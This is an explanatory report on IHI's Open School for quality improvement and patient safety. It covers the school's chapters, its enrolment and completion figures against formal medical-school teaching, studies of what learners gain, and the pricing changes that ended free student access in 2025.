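The basic difficulty for chapters is that their leaders graduate. IHI addressed this as early as December 2010, when it held a breakfast session for chapters on fundraising, constitutions and handing over to new leaders. At the University of North Texas Health Science Center in Fort Worth, the chapter faded during the pandemic lockdowns. Three students, one from public health and two from the medical school, revived it, and by early 2023 it had 36 members. They set up a five-member board with no president or other titles, so that whoever had no exam that week could take charge.

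The three students had each been looking for a group that brought different professions together. They met through SaferCare Texas, the university's patient safety department, which oversees the chapter (UNT Health Science Center's *Students revive HSC’s IHI Open School Chapter*). The department had permanent staff who still remembered the chapter after its previous leaders left, and the students might never have met without those staff.

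There appears to be no published count of active chapters for 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear how much IHI still does for them. IHI once employed a community manager to support the network, and it still mentioned local chapters in a press release in October 2021. In 2024 it started an online community for faculty who teach with the courses. Its notices for Open School users since then, up to November 2026, cover courses and subscriptions but do not mention chapters.

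Some chapters are still active. The Emory IHI Open School Chapter has advertised a 2026 case competition for students from any American college or university. On its website, the chapter also still invites students to take free online courses, which IHI stopped offering in May 2025.

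## How many people did it reach, and how does that compare with formal teaching?

The Open School has probably taught at least one course to several hundred thousand people, and perhaps to more than a million. IHI's best-known figure, nine million, counts course completions rather than people. Formal teaching reaches every student at a school that requires it, but some schools that report teaching patient safety give it only a few hours.

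### Four ways of counting

IHI has published figures for registrations, people who finished at least one course, people who earned the certificate, and course completions. Suppose one nursing student opens an account and never comes back, another finishes only QI 101, and a third finishes all 13 courses for the Basic Certificate. Together they account for three registrations, two people who finished at least one course, one certificate, and 14 course completions.

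| Date | People registered | People who finished a course | People with the certificate | Course completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 12,000 | – | – | – |
| September 2010 | over 38,000 | 9,000 | 700 | – |
| May 2012 | 93,895 | 59,965 | 3,923 | – |
| February 2014 | – | at least 84,220 | – | over 1 million |
| Between 2012 and 2021 | – | 238,357 | 46,883 | – |
| October 2021 | over 1 million | – | – | over 7 million |
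| Mid-2025 | – | – | – | over 9 million |

The registrations up to 2012 cover only students and residents, while the figures for 2014, 2021 and 2025 also include working professionals.

By May 2009, 12,000 students had registered and about 4,000 medical students were taking classes, according to O'Reilly. For the program's second anniversary, IHI Open School (2010) announced more than 38,000 registered students and residents, as well as 8,000 faculty and deans. Fewer than one in four of those students and residents had finished a course.

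By May 2012, IHI had registered 93,895 students and junior doctors. It put the number of people who had taken a course at 59,965, and 3,923 had earned the certificate:

3,923 ÷ 59,965 ≈ 6.5 percent

Course takers rose from about 24 percent of registrations to 64 percent in under two years, which seems too fast. IHI may have counted people who started a course but didn't finish it, or counted faculty and hospital staff as course takers but not as registrations. The certificate rate is less puzzling, since it was about 8 percent in 2010.

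The low certificate rate means that in 2012 more than nine out of ten course takers had not completed the full introduction to the subject. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a student who wants to run one small project may need only the courses on aims and test cycles, and a teacher may assign only one course.

The certificate completion rate was later higher, at about 20 percent. According to an undated page by the Emory IHI Open School chapter, 238,357 students and residents had completed one course, and 46,883 had completed all 16 then required for the certificate. The page must date from after May 2012, because its totals are so much larger than those from that month. It probably dates from before the autumn of 2021, because by then MCRH, Michigan's rural health center, was guiding hospital staff through a certificate of 13 courses. Early learners had had more time to finish by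 the date of the Emory page, and some schools and employers had begun to require the courses, but IHI has not published figures showing how much either affected the rate.

### How many people are behind nine million completions?

If every learner had taken exactly the 13 courses for the certificate, nine million completions would represent:

9,000,000 ÷ 13 ≈ 692,000 people

The true number could be higher because many people took only one or two courses, or lower because the catalogue now has 39 courses and a keen learner can take far more than 13.

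In an anniversary press release, IHI (2021) reported over a million people enrolled online and in chapters and over seven million courses completed, or roughly seven courses per person. Some of those people had finished nothing, so the average among those who had finished at least one course must have been higher. If that average still held in 2025, the nine million completions came from fewer than about 1.3 million people, though this ceiling is rough because both of IHI's totals are rounded.

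Other totals are harder to use because their sources don't define a learner, who might be anyone with an account. *Quality Improvement Academy* (2019), a prospectus from South Eastern HSC Trust, a health service in Northern Ireland, put the Open School's membership at more than 500,000 learners. HSCQI, the region's quality improvement body, has put it at more than 900,000.

A few large institutions can also add many completions. IHI's newsletter article *1,000,000 Course Completions … and Five Fun Facts About the Open School Courses* (2014) reported that students at Western Governors University, an online university based in Salt Lake City, had completed 52,926 courses, and staff at Hamad Medical Corporation in Qatar had completed 36,702. Together, these made up about 9 percent of the first million completions worldwide. If each Western Governors student had completed 16 courses, the university's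 total would represent only about 3,300 students.

At that point, 84,220 people had finished QI 101, the most popular course. Since at least that many people had finished a course, the million completions averaged fewer than 12 per person. The Emory chapter's figures show how much the most committed learners can add to the total. At 16 courses each, the 46,883 certificate holders would have produced about 750,000 completions, although they were only a fifth of the students and residents who had finished a course.

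### Staff and students who had to take the courses

Many of the learners were hospital staff rather than students looking for something their schools didn't teach. IHI also sells the courses to hospitals, which use them to train staff at all levels. Hamad Medical Corporation's *IHI Open School Online Courses* describes a scheme for about 1,000 employees a year, chosen by a coordinator in each facility or department. The South Eastern trust required people on its improvement program to take eight Open School modules.

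The number of continuing education credits redeemed gives a rough idea of how many completions came from people already in practice. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists collect these credits to keep their licences, and IHI says more than 1.7 million have been redeemed. The 13 certificate courses carry 17.75 credits in total, or about 1.4 each. If other courses carry about the same, nine million completions could have earned some 12 million credits, so professionals redeemed about one-seventh of the possible total. Their share of completions is probably larger, because some would not have needed to claim credits.

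The total also includes trainees who were required to take the courses. *Science of quality improvement*, an account of a residency program in Qatar, describes six Open School courses that all residents complete within two years. The program uses them as one measure of whether residents understand quality improvement well enough to progress. *Interactive Patient Safety and Quality Improvement capstone during transition-to-residency program* describes a medical school that requires online IHI modules in its four-year curriculum. A student there belongs in both the Open School's figures and any count of students who received formal teaching.

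For these reasons, nobody can work out from IHI's totals what share of American medical students the program reached. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) guide *Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* (2024) gives national figures of 96,000 medical students and 153,000 residents, or 249,000 together. The Emory chapter's page gives a similar total of 238,357 students and residents, but that figure covers every health profession and many countries, and it includes people who had graduated years earlier. It therefore doesn't show that the Open School reached nearly all American medical students and residents.

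The program's 4,000 medical students in 2009 would equal about 4 percent of today's American medical students. American medical schools had fewer students in 2009, so the share then could have been slightly higher if all 4,000 were American. That is unlikely, since the program already had chapters in 12 countries.

### How many medical schools taught the subject?

Estimates of formal teaching vary even more than those for the Open School. *Impact of Patient Safety Mandates on Medical Education in the United States* (Kane, Brannen and Kern, 2008) reported 10.4 percent, or 13 of 125 schools, for roughly the period when the program began. That is lower than both the LCME's two-thirds and the clerkship directors' 25 percent.

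Kane and colleagues searched a national database in which medical schools recorded the content of their courses. They looked for "patient safety" and related terms such as "medication error" in the courses of students graduating in 2007 and 2008. Their definition included electives, which made it broader in one way than the LCME's. Many of the courses they found had no specific content on preventing accidental injury from medical care. The researchers acknowledged that schools may have entered only brief descriptions, so 10.4 percent is probably too low.

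The clerkship directors' survey is the best guide to change over time, because researchers repeated it. In 2012, Jain and colleagues received answers from 99 directors, 82 percent of those they asked. Of those who answered the question about a patient safety curriculum, 45.6 percent said their school had one, up from 25 percent six years earlier. But only 20 percent of directors were satisfied with their students' competence in safety at the end of the clerkship. The most common obstacles were a lack of faculty time (78 percent) and a lack of trained faculty (65 percent).

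A later survey covered a broader subject. Musick, in *Challenges and Barriers to Integrating Health Systems Science in Medical School Curricula*, describes how the American Medical Association (AMA) approached all 155 American schools that grant the M.D. in 2020–21. Health systems science includes quality improvement and teamwork, but also health policy, population health and the cost of care. The AMA's researchers interviewed curriculum leaders for 15 minutes or sent them an online survey, and then checked the answers against the schools' websites and other public information. They sorted schools by how far the subject had entered the curriculum:

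- 14 percent had integrated it deeply.
- 33 percent had integrated it moderately.
- 28 percent taught it in isolation from other subjects.
- 25 percent had only sparse coverage.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier 25 and 45.6 percent, because a school could do well on health policy and population health while teaching little about medication errors. Fifteen minutes is also a short time to describe four years of teaching. Schools had some reason to present their efforts favourably, since the AMA had been promoting health systems science since 2013. Even so, about half of them fell into the bottom two groups.

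Reformers had hoped for more by then. In *Teaching for Quality*, a report prepared for the AAMC in about 2012, Headrick, Baron and colleagues imagined a 2022 in which quality improvement and patient safety were part of every stage of a doctor's training.

### What "covers the topic" can mean

A decade after the Open School's launch, a school could still tell the LCME that it covered patient safety if it gave just one lecture on it. On the questionnaire for 2018–19 to 2020–21, as reproduced in AAMC's *Curriculum Reports*, schools were to tick each topic "included in one or more required courses". The AAMC's chart of the results also includes schools that offer a topic only in an elective, which most of their students may never take.

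Medical schools can cover patient safety without teaching much of it, as a more detailed survey in Japan found. *Patient safety education at Japanese medical schools* reports on this 2010 national survey, to which 48 of 80 schools replied. All but one (97.9 percent) covered patient safety in some form, but only 29.8 percent of those required a course devoted to it. Public schools spent an average of 9.6 hours on the subject and private schools 8.1, with very wide variation. The survey may also overstate how much teaching there was, if schools with little to report were less likely to reply.

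*Curriculum Content Report* (Olive, 2019), an internal list from East Tennessee State University's medical school, gives examples of such coverage. It includes everything in the four-year course that matched terms such as "quality" and "patient safety". Some entries clearly qualify, such as two first-year sessions on medical errors and apologies, and a fourth-year assignment that required students to analyse care with quality improvement methods and make changes. Others are only loosely related. The anatomy course is listed because it covered the neck bones in relation to moving injured patients safely, and the surgery clerkship because it taught sterile technique, which surgeons would have taught without any patient safety movement.

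Olive's list also includes Open School material. Second-year students had to complete two lessons from each of PS 101 and PS 102 before a case discussion. Since most courses have a third lesson, a student who did only the assigned work might never be counted as completing a course. IHI's total therefore leaves out some people the program taught.

In a spring 2012 survey at one American medical school, 79 percent of respondents reported previous exposure to patient safety, but only 47 percent reported exposure to quality improvement. A school that combines the two subjects under one heading could easily give a misleading impression of how many of its students have encountered quality improvement.

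More recent national figures are hard to find because the AAMC now keeps survey results from 2023 onwards on a password-protected system for schools and hospitals. The public summaries it featured in late 2026 covered topics such as nutrition, anatomy, addiction and artificial intelligence, but not patient safety. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the share of schools with a real safety curriculum has kept rising since 2012.

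### Residency programs

Residents are more likely than medical students to receive formal teaching, because their accreditor, the ACGME, requires it. Kane and colleagues examined its requirements for eight specialties and found that all of them mentioned patient safety by July 2007, though each program could decide how much to teach.

In September 2021, researchers emailed a survey to the officials responsible for residency training at 650 American institutions. Of the 50 institutions in the final analysis, 94 percent provided patient safety training and 88 percent provided quality improvement training. The researchers reported mandatory training at 83 percent for patient safety and 71 percent for quality improvement.

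The 71 percent figure for quality improvement evidently leaves out institutions that had no training or didn't answer, because it is based on 27 institutions with mandatory training and 11 with voluntary training. If the patient-safety figure was calculated the same way, then about 78 percent of all 50 institutions (83 percent of 94 percent) required patient-safety training.

The sample is a bigger problem. More than half of the emails never arrived, and only 19 percent of the officials who could have replied did so. Officials interested in safety were probably more willing to answer 34 questions about it. The survey is decent evidence that compulsory training is common among residency programs, but the true national figure could be well below 78 percent.

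The most common methods were online modules and lectures, so formal teaching for residents often resembles an Open School course. Some hospitals may even use Open School courses as their formal teaching.

### Hours, tests and students who aren't interested

The Open School offered more teaching than many schools did. Its full certificate takes 17.75 hours, about twice the average at the Japanese schools, and only the longest courses in the older research on medical students took more time. But a single course averages about 80 minutes, and only 6.5 percent of course takers had the certificate in 2012, so many of them may have received less teaching than a typical Japanese medical student.

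Everyone who finished an Open School course had passed the same multiple-choice questions, wherever they lived, while medical schools had no equivalent test. Headrick and colleagues complained that few educators had defined a quality and safety curriculum or assessed what learners gained from it. They cited a review of more than 16,000 studies of quality improvement teaching for clinicians, of which only 39 both described the curriculum well and evaluated it objectively. The AAMC has since set out what a new resident should be able to do, but it does not intend schools to use the list for high-stakes exams, or accreditors to judge schools by it.

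But a school can set harder tasks than an online quiz, such as the fourth-year assignment at East Tennessee. Many schools probably don't require anything that demanding, but the Open School could do so only through its optional Practicum.

The clearest advantage of formal teaching is that it reaches students who would never have signed up for a voluntary course. Those students will still write drug orders when they become residents. At the University of Chicago's medical school, the Open School chapter had 25 members in the spring of 2009. Its student leader, Caitlin Schaninger, told American Medical News a year later that there had been no time set aside for teaching these topics to every student. She thought the training should not be optional, since every doctor needs it.

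A different online course, on malnutrition, gives some idea of how much a requirement affects completion. *Implementing effective eLearning for scaling up global capacity building* compares the course's completion rates at universities and health care institutions in Ghana. Between 75 and 100 percent of learners finished it where it was part of required work, compared with between 25 and 39 percent at three academic institutions that offered it as an extra. Having a computer or internet access at home made no detectable difference. The gap is large, although the institutions also differed in other ways and the requirement was not randomly assigned.

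Organised support may help too, even when people have chosen to take part. In February 2024, over 200 health professionals from 40 institutions across Africa began the Basic Certificate as a group, and 155 finished all 13 courses, according to ACQUIRE's *Congratulations Cohort 1 Theory 2024* (2024). That is up to three-quarters of the group, compared with 6.5 percent of course takers in 2012. The comparison favours the group because its members had signed up for the whole certificate, while many of the earlier learners may have wanted only a course or two.

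## What do learners gain from it?

People who take the Open School courses probably learn something about quality improvement and feel readier to try it, but hardly anyone has tested the courses separately from other training. Most researchers have studied programs that combined them with classes, mentors and hospital projects, so they can't say how much the courses contributed. There is less evidence that the training changes what people do at work, and very little that it helps patients.

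### Four levels of evidence

Educators often judge training by the Kirkpatrick model, which sorts results into four levels. Stanley, Kronlage and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a quality improvement experiential platform into medical student education*, used it to assess a project in student-run clinics. The levels are:

- Reaction: whether learners liked the training and found it useful.
- Learning: what they know, believe and can do afterwards.
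- Behaviour: whether they use it at work.
- Results: whether care gets better.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A student might enjoy QI 104 and learn to read a run chart but never plot one at work, or might plot one every week on a ward where care doesn't improve. In *Virtual adaptation of traditional healthcare quality improvement training in response to COVID-19*, Khurshid, De Brún and colleagues (2020) reviewed 19 studies of quality improvement training that was at least partly online, and warned that even satisfaction and knowledge may not go together.

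Course completions are weak evidence of learning, because a learner who passes the tests might have scored nearly as well before starting.

### The courses by themselves

Only one published study appears to include a group that took the Open School courses alone. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Two Teaching Strategies to Improve Nursing Students Knowledge*, Maxwell (2015) assigned ten courses to nursing students at a private university in the southeastern United States. Thirty-three students took only the courses, and another 31 also attended a weekly two-hour seminar for eight weeks. Before and after, both groups answered questions about their knowledge, attitudes and comfort with the skills.

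Students who took only the courses became more comfortable with quality improvement and patient safety skills. Attitudes didn't change in either group. The seminar group did better overall on quality improvement (p = 0.028), but the groups showed no detectable difference on patient safety (p = 0.59).

The safety result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from the seminar, because only 64 students were included, and Maxwell advised caution for that reason. In quality improvement, the seminar group might have gained as much from 16 hours of further reading as from its 16 extra hours of teaching. A third of the 97 students who agreed to take part didn't finish. If bored students were more likely to drop out, both groups' results look better than they should.

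Every student in Maxwell's study took the courses, so Maxwell had no comparison group and couldn't measure what the courses added to an ordinary term of nursing school. No published study seems to have compared students who took only the Open School courses with students who took none.

A spring 2012 survey at the University of North Carolina, answered by 450 of the school's 790 medical students, allows a rougher comparison between students who recalled some teaching on these subjects and those who didn't. The 79 percent of respondents who recalled formal or informal teaching on patient safety averaged 57 percent on a short test of the subject, against 47 percent for the others. On quality improvement, where the questions came from the Open School's own curriculum, the averages were 60 and 55 percent. The researchers adjusted both sets of averages because students who had a second advanced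 degree, or were working towards one, tended to do better.

These gaps are small. The safety test had four questions, so a difference of ten percentage points is less than half a question. Also, only 35 of the students in that comparison recalled no teaching.

The survey also can't show that teaching caused the difference. Students who find patient safety interesting may read about it on their own and also remember the one lecture that mentioned it. They would then score higher than classmates who forgot the same lecture, and would report having had teaching, even if the lecture taught neither group anything. The survey measured students only once, so there were no earlier scores to compare. It also covered teaching of any kind, which makes it poor evidence about the Open School.

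### Testing whether students can plan an improvement

Learners taking the Quality Improvement Knowledge Application Tool (QIKAT) write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. They read three short cases of care that needs improving and, for each, propose an aim, a way to measure progress and a change to try.

In one common scoring system, each case is worth five points. The aim earns two points if it is excellent and one if it is good. A good measure, a feasible change and answers that are consistent with each other earn one point each.

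Suppose a case described the invented ward with the out-of-date medication lists. A student who aimed to have a pharmacist check 80 percent of the lists by 30 June would probably get both points for the aim. The measure would be the share of lists checked, and a feasible change would be to send the pharmacist on the morning round. A student with the same aim who proposed to measure only waiting times would lose the point for the measure and probably the one for fit. Writing a plan is harder than taking a quiz, but it still tests learning rather than behaviour, because students spend minutes writing the plan rather than the months it would take to carry it out.

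Tartaglia and Walker (2015), in *Effectiveness of a quality improvement curriculum for medical students*, gave the QIKAT to fourth-year students at Ohio State University. Twenty-two had taken an honours elective with about 40 hours of quality improvement over nine months. They completed the Open School's quality improvement courses, wrote a reflective essay, met twice with an expert and worked on a project with a faculty mentor. The 12 controls had received only the standard teaching of Institute of Medicine reports and a one-hour online module. The elective students averaged 11.73 out of 15 and the controls 6.17.

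That gap is about 2.7 times the typical spread of scores within each group. Students who volunteer for an honours elective may be unusually able or keen, and Tartaglia and Walker didn't test them beforehand because they worried that students would learn from the first test. Still, the difference is so large that the elective probably caused much of it.

The Open School's contribution is much harder to estimate. At today's average of about 80 minutes per course, five quality improvement courses would take less than seven hours, or roughly a sixth of the elective. The rest included the mentored project, which may have taught students more about aims and measures than any online lesson did.

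The students' self-ratings would have been a poor substitute for the test. The controls rated their comfort with writing a clear aim at 3.00 out of 4, not significantly below the elective students' 3.32. But aims account for two-fifths of the points on the QIKAT, and the controls earned only 41 percent of the total. Confidence was also an unreliable guide in the Baylor workshops.

Aredo, Ding and colleagues tested 27 Stanford students before and after an elective in 2017–18 (*Implementation and evaluation of an elective quality improvement curriculum for preclinical students*, 2023). Nearly all were first-year medical students. They watched online videos, worked through interactive safety cases and could attend three 50-minute discussions, which became compulsory in the spring. Twenty-three also joined a hospital project. The 30 controls had not signed up for the elective and were paid to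 take the tests.

The elective students' average rose from 6.2 to 8.2 out of 10 on one quiz and from 4.9 to 6.6 on another, while the controls' scores barely changed. On a revised QIKAT, scored out of 27, the elective students stayed level, at 13.2 and then 13.0, but the controls fell from 14.0 to 11.4. Aredo and colleagues think the second set of cases was harder, in which case a level score would reflect improvement. The paid controls may also have tried less hard the second time, although their quiz scores didn't drop.

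The Open School courses were optional in Stanford's elective, and the article doesn't report how many students took them. Three students praised the courses in written comments, and two of them mentioned the time the courses required. The study provides almost no evidence about the Open School, though it is fairly good evidence for the elective itself.

The pediatric residency at Inova Children's Hospital in Virginia might seem to isolate the courses' effect better, because its teachers changed the program step by step. *Using QI Methodology to Improve a Program's QI Curriculum* (Port and Donnelly, 2022) reports the average revised QIKAT score for each graduating class.

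| Residents tested | Number | Average score (percent) | Main change to the teaching that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program, 2014 | 35 | 50 | – |
| Class of 2015 | 9 | 64 | Lectures began |
| Class of 2016 | 5 | 67 | Open School courses replaced the core lectures, and workshops followed |
| Class of 2017 | 9 | 89 | Residents did small practice projects individually instead of in groups |
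| Class of 2018 | 12 | 88 | Each resident had to join one of a few larger group projects |
| Class of 2019 | 13 | 95 | Project teams had regular check-ins |
| Class of 2020 | 13 | 94 | Residents took turns leading the projects |

Scores barely changed when the Open School courses replaced lectures, then rose by 22 points when residents began doing their own practice projects. The projects may not have caused that rise, because the program now places both the courses and the projects in the first year of residency. If it always did, the classes of 2016 and 2017 had already finished that year when the program made these changes, and the rise needs another explanation. The classes were also very small, and the program's director scored the tests. The table is much better evidence for the program as a whole than for any one part of it.

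### What students thought of the courses

Ratings from a compulsory course are more informative than ratings from volunteers, who tend to like what they chose. Vanderbilt University has required its medical students to study quality improvement since January 2015, in three month-long blocks at four hours a week. Students take Open School courses, do readings and weekly assignments, and run a project with two Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles. *Creating a Quality Improvement Course for Undergraduate Medical Education* (2018) reports that 132 students finished all three blocks in the first two years and completed 110 projects. On 273 evaluation forms, 70 percent of the answers rated the clinical relevance highly, and 62 percent agreed that the block had motivated the student to keep learning about quality improvement. These ratings are respectable for a compulsory course, but they cover whole blocks,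 including the projects, rather than the Open School courses alone.

*Evaluating the Effects of Quality Improvement Training on Rural and Tribal Medical Track Students* (Schumacher, Freudenthaler and Elbon) surveyed Oklahoma State University medical students who had taken the 13 Open School certificate courses and designed a project in autumn 2022. Of the 40 students, 29 replied and rated the online courses separately. Forty-five percent had a positive opinion of the courses and 14 percent a negative one. Only 21 percent found them very or extremely useful, compared with 93 percent for a project planning workbook written by the instructor.

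The workbook had an obvious advantage, since it contained templates for a required assignment and the instructor also led the survey. Timing hurt the courses as well, since one student complained that they were due right after final exams. Still, 79 percent of respondents rated the courses moderately useful at best, which is disappointing for almost 18 hours of work. Residents may be more receptive. Khurshid and colleagues reviewed a study of 11 ear, nose and throat residents in which more than half found the Open School courses extremely or very worthwhile.

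The North Carolina students had low expectations of online courses in general. Teigland, Blasiak and colleagues (2013), in *Patient safety and quality improvement education*, asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how helpful various methods would be. For learning about patient safety, computer modules averaged 2.4 and large lectures 2.6, while doctors' accounts of real mistakes averaged 4.5 and patients' accounts 4.1. For quality improvement, computer modules again averaged 2.4, and projects with real patients averaged 3.9.

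Students can be wrong about what will help them, though. Students in the Stanford elective expected its online videos to be moderately important, but afterwards rated them 3.9 out of 5, behind only the project (4.5) and meetings with the project mentor (4.3). They rated the Open School courses neutrally, perhaps partly because some students had skipped them. Teigland and colleagues also mention a survey in Singapore in which about 70 percent of medical students favoured learning about patient safety online, so not all students dislike computer modules.

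### Changes at work and for patients

Stanley and colleagues reported gains at all four levels of the Kirkpatrick model. Between July 2022 and April 2023, 23 medical students at the University of Florida formed teams at four student-run free clinics to try to shorten patients' visits. They looked for causes of delay and completed 18 Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles. The median visit fell from 125.3 to 112.7 minutes, and the run chart showed a shift.

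The students used the method in a real clinic, which is evidence about behaviour. However, each team was expected to complete at least three cycles, so the project shows what students can do with coaching and a deadline more than what they would choose to do later. The shorter visits are a real but modest benefit to patients. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that there were no comparison clinics, so something else may have shortened the visits.

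The Open School's part in this is unclear. The project's leaders encouraged everyone to earn the Basic Certificate but did not report how many did. In a survey after the project, the 15 participants who replied rated their attitudes, knowledge and skills much higher than 43 other students rated theirs (187 points against 149). But 13 of those 15 also belonged to a special track in quality and safety, compared with 5 of the 43. The track includes the Open School certificate, seminars and faculty mentoring. The participants' higher scores could therefore come from the clinic project, the certificate, the rest of the track, or the interest that led them to sign up.

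Inova followed its residents for longer. Since the program began, 11 of its clinical projects, about 69 percent, had improved how the hospital delivered care. Three had improved results for patients, or 60 percent of the projects that measured them. Graduating residents in 2020 said they had each disclosed two to four medical errors to patients, up from an average of one in 2017, though they filed no more safety reports than before. Twelve former residents had completed another 14 improvement projects since leaving.

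Much of this rests on residents' own reports, and some of them might have run projects anyway. It is still some of the best evidence that a program using the Open School changed what doctors later did. But the program lasted three years and had a funded director who coached the teams. Nobody seems to have followed people who took only the online courses to see whether they behaved differently on a ward.

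### Are online courses enough without practice?

Online courses may work for teaching facts. *Effects of a case-based interactive e-learning course on knowledge and attitudes* reports that third-year medical students' average knowledge score rose from 36 to 76 percent after an online patient-safety course other than the Open School's, based on the 224 of 321 students with complete results. In their review, Khurshid and colleagues describe a fully online course for 500 residents and faculty at the University of California. Scores rose there too, and learners preferred the course's quizzes to classroom lectures, but the reviewers thought quizzes of this kind were better suited to reinforcing other teaching than to replacing it.

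The case for online courses alone is much weaker when the goal is to improve care. The programs with good QIKAT scores or successful projects all gave learners practice and someone to advise them. This doesn't prove that practice made the difference, since no one has run the same program without it, but there are no comparable results for the courses alone.

The courses can free up class time for practice. If students learn at home what a run chart is, their teacher can spend the class helping them interpret one from their own hospital. Educators call this a flipped classroom. The Mayo Clinic tried it with internal medicine residents, using IHI's online courses, and those residents gained more knowledge than colleagues who took the traditional version. They valued the classroom sessions more than the online part, according to Khurshid and colleagues. Students may therefore underrate online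 courses by crediting the discussion for progress that the preparation made possible.

Inova's experience supports this defence. Residents who missed one of the original lectures had trouble following the next. Once the program required the Open School courses, everyone could cover the basics, and the workshops could concentrate on using the tools.

The time saved is useful only if a school has someone to teach the class and supervise the projects. Inova had too few suitably trained faculty, so it cut the number of projects from ten in 2015 to three or four a year, which let the director coach each team more often. The share of projects that achieved an improvement rose from four in ten to three out of three. When IHI started the Open School, it had in mind students whose schools have no such teacher. These students can take the online courses but may have to find a mentor and a project alone.

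## How was it paid for, and why did free access end?

Foundation grants helped IHI start the Open School. Hospitals and working professionals later bought subscriptions, while students took the courses free. IHI closed the free student accounts on 1 May 2025, citing rising technology costs. Schools can now buy access for $25 per student per year, but a student whose school doesn't subscribe may have to pay about $400.

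### Grants and subscriptions

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, was an early funder, giving IHI $150,000 in 2008 for the Open School's launch. Its list of grants to IHI, *Institute for Healthcare Improvement*, also records $110,000 in 2006 for planning "a program on healthcare improvement", which may have been an early version of the Open School.

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, which supports education for the health professions, later paid for IHI to work with six medical and nursing schools. They taught quality and safety to students of different professions together, and the Open School helped report the results. The Macy Foundation's *Retooling for Quality and Safety* reports 1,374 student encounters in one academic year, though a student who attended three sessions may be counted three times. The grant paid for this project, but the free courses needed a steadier source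 of money.

In January 2010, IHI announced three new quality improvement courses that were free to any student who registered (IHI Open School, 2010). By October 2011, it was selling 12-month subscriptions to individual professionals and to organisations, while students, residents and the faculty who taught them paid nothing. A professional's subscription once cost $349 a year and had risen to $399 by 2025. In 2024, IHI charged hospitals $4,999 for 50 people and $18,999 for 500.

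Professionals were partly paying for continuing education credits, which students don't need, so IHI could give students the same lessons without losing many paying customers. There appear to be no public accounts for the Open School alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cost of free student access the subscriptions covered, or whether IHI made up any shortfall from other income.

### How free access narrowed

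IHI cut back free access in two stages. After a software upgrade in August 2023, it split its courses into a paid version with credits and a free "Student Version" without them. The free version covered only the 13 courses for the Basic Certificate, so a student who wanted PS 201, the course on root cause analysis, had to pay for it.

IHI also ended free access for faculty, deans and administrators, 8,000 of whom had registered by 2010. The program's director had told Relias Media that the most interesting development for IHI was the interest from faculty, who were working the material into their own classes. Under the new rules, teachers could still send a class to QI 104 for free but had to pay to open it themselves. Only group subscribers got the teaching materials and the reports showing which students had finished.

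The second stage ended free accounts altogether. IHI began telling schools about the change in autumn 2024, and students had until 30 April 2025 to finish their courses. It refused all requests for extensions. Former users can still download certificates they have earned, but they need a subscription to reopen the lessons.

Some schools had been requiring the courses while their students used free accounts. If a school still expected students to take the courses after 1 May, IHI's prepared answer advised them to tell their instructor that the school had to buy a subscription. This suggests that IHI expected some schools to be unprepared, even after several months' notice.

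### Why IHI said it had to charge

IHI said it had kept the courses free for 17 years, but that rising technology and infrastructure costs had made this hard to sustain. It gave no figures. The explanation is plausible because IHI had recently replaced its course software, brought the site up to a recognised standard for users with disabilities, and kept revising the courses.

IHI may also have ended free access because free accounts competed with its paid subscriptions for schools. In 2024 a school could pay thousands of dollars for a group subscription or tell its students to open free accounts. The subscription offered more courses, credits and reports, but a school that only wanted its students to earn the Basic Certificate had little reason to buy it. IHI didn't give this as a reason, but it introduced a cheaper plan for schools just before it removed the free accounts, and it urged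 schools whose students had them to switch.

### What a school pays

The new plan costs $25 per user for 12 months. In *Introducing a New Group Subscription for Institutions of Higher Learning*, IHI promised that schools would pay only for the number of users they needed, whereas the older price list had fixed subscription sizes. For schools that were already paying, the new price was a large cut from what IHI charged them in 2024.

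| Students | Price in 2024 | Price at $25 each | Reduction (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $4,999 | $1,250 | 75 |
| 100 | $7,499 | $2,500 | 67 |
| 250 | $12,499 | $6,250 | 50 |
| 500 | $18,999 | $12,500 | 34 |

The cheaper $25 plan started with only the 13 certificate courses and no continuing education credits, while the 2024 price covered the full catalogue and credits. IHI was still charging $25 in November 2026, and by then the plan included a fourteenth course.

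For a school with 150 students:

150 × $25 = $3,750 a year

In 2024 the same school would probably have needed the 250-person plan, which cost $12,499. But if its students had been using free accounts, its bill has risen from nothing to $3,750.

The total also depends on how the school schedules the courses. Suppose it admits 150 students a year to a four-year programme. If students take all 13 courses in their first year, the school pays $3,750 a year. If it spreads the courses over all four years, 600 students need access at once, and it pays $15,000 a year. Fitting everything into one year is therefore cheaper, although the Lucian Leape Institute's panel wanted safety teaching to continue throughout medical school.

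### What a student pays without a school subscription

IHI offers the $25 price only to groups of at least ten users, and the buyer must prove that it is an educational institution or a residency program. A student whose school doesn't subscribe has to buy an individual plan, which cost $399 in 2025, more than the $250 a school would pay for ten students.

The individual plan includes 38 courses and continuing education credits, but a student who only wants the Basic Certificate needs just 13 of the courses and none of the credits. In 2025, narrower plans offered the patient safety courses for $249 and the quality improvement courses for $210, but buying both for $459 would still have left out three courses that the certificate requires. IHI also sells some courses singly, which may suit a student who needs only one. It says that scholarships "may be available" to individual subscribers in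 financial hardship, but it doesn't say how many it awards or who qualifies.

IHI has also offered three free sample courses: L 101 on leadership, PS 101 on patient safety and QI 102 on the Model for Improvement. They covered how to write an aim statement but not how to read a run chart, which is taught in QI 104. This offer may also have lapsed, because IHI advertised it alongside the old $349 price and the free student accounts that have since closed.

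These prices are much harder to afford in poor countries. Where the average income is $1,000 a year, a $399 subscription costs almost five months' income. IHI lists the same $25 price for schools in every country. The free accounts had mattered in poor countries, since the program had chapters in 54 countries by 2012.

The cost also depends heavily on whether a group qualifies for the school plan. Access for 200 health workers, about the number in the African group that began the certificate together in 2024, would cost $5,000 at the school price and $79,800 if each bought an individual plan at the 2025 price. To pay less than the individual price, a hospital or charity organising such a group would have to be accepted by IHI as an educational institution or negotiate another group rate.

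### How schools and residencies responded

Nobody seems to have published a count of the schools that subscribed, dropped the courses or switched to something else. IHI's running total of course completions doesn't help either, because it is rounded so coarsely that it could easily stay the same despite a sharp fall in use. IHI gave the total as over nine million in both mid-2025 and 2026, but it had been growing by only about half a million a year, so it might not have reached ten million by then even at that rate.

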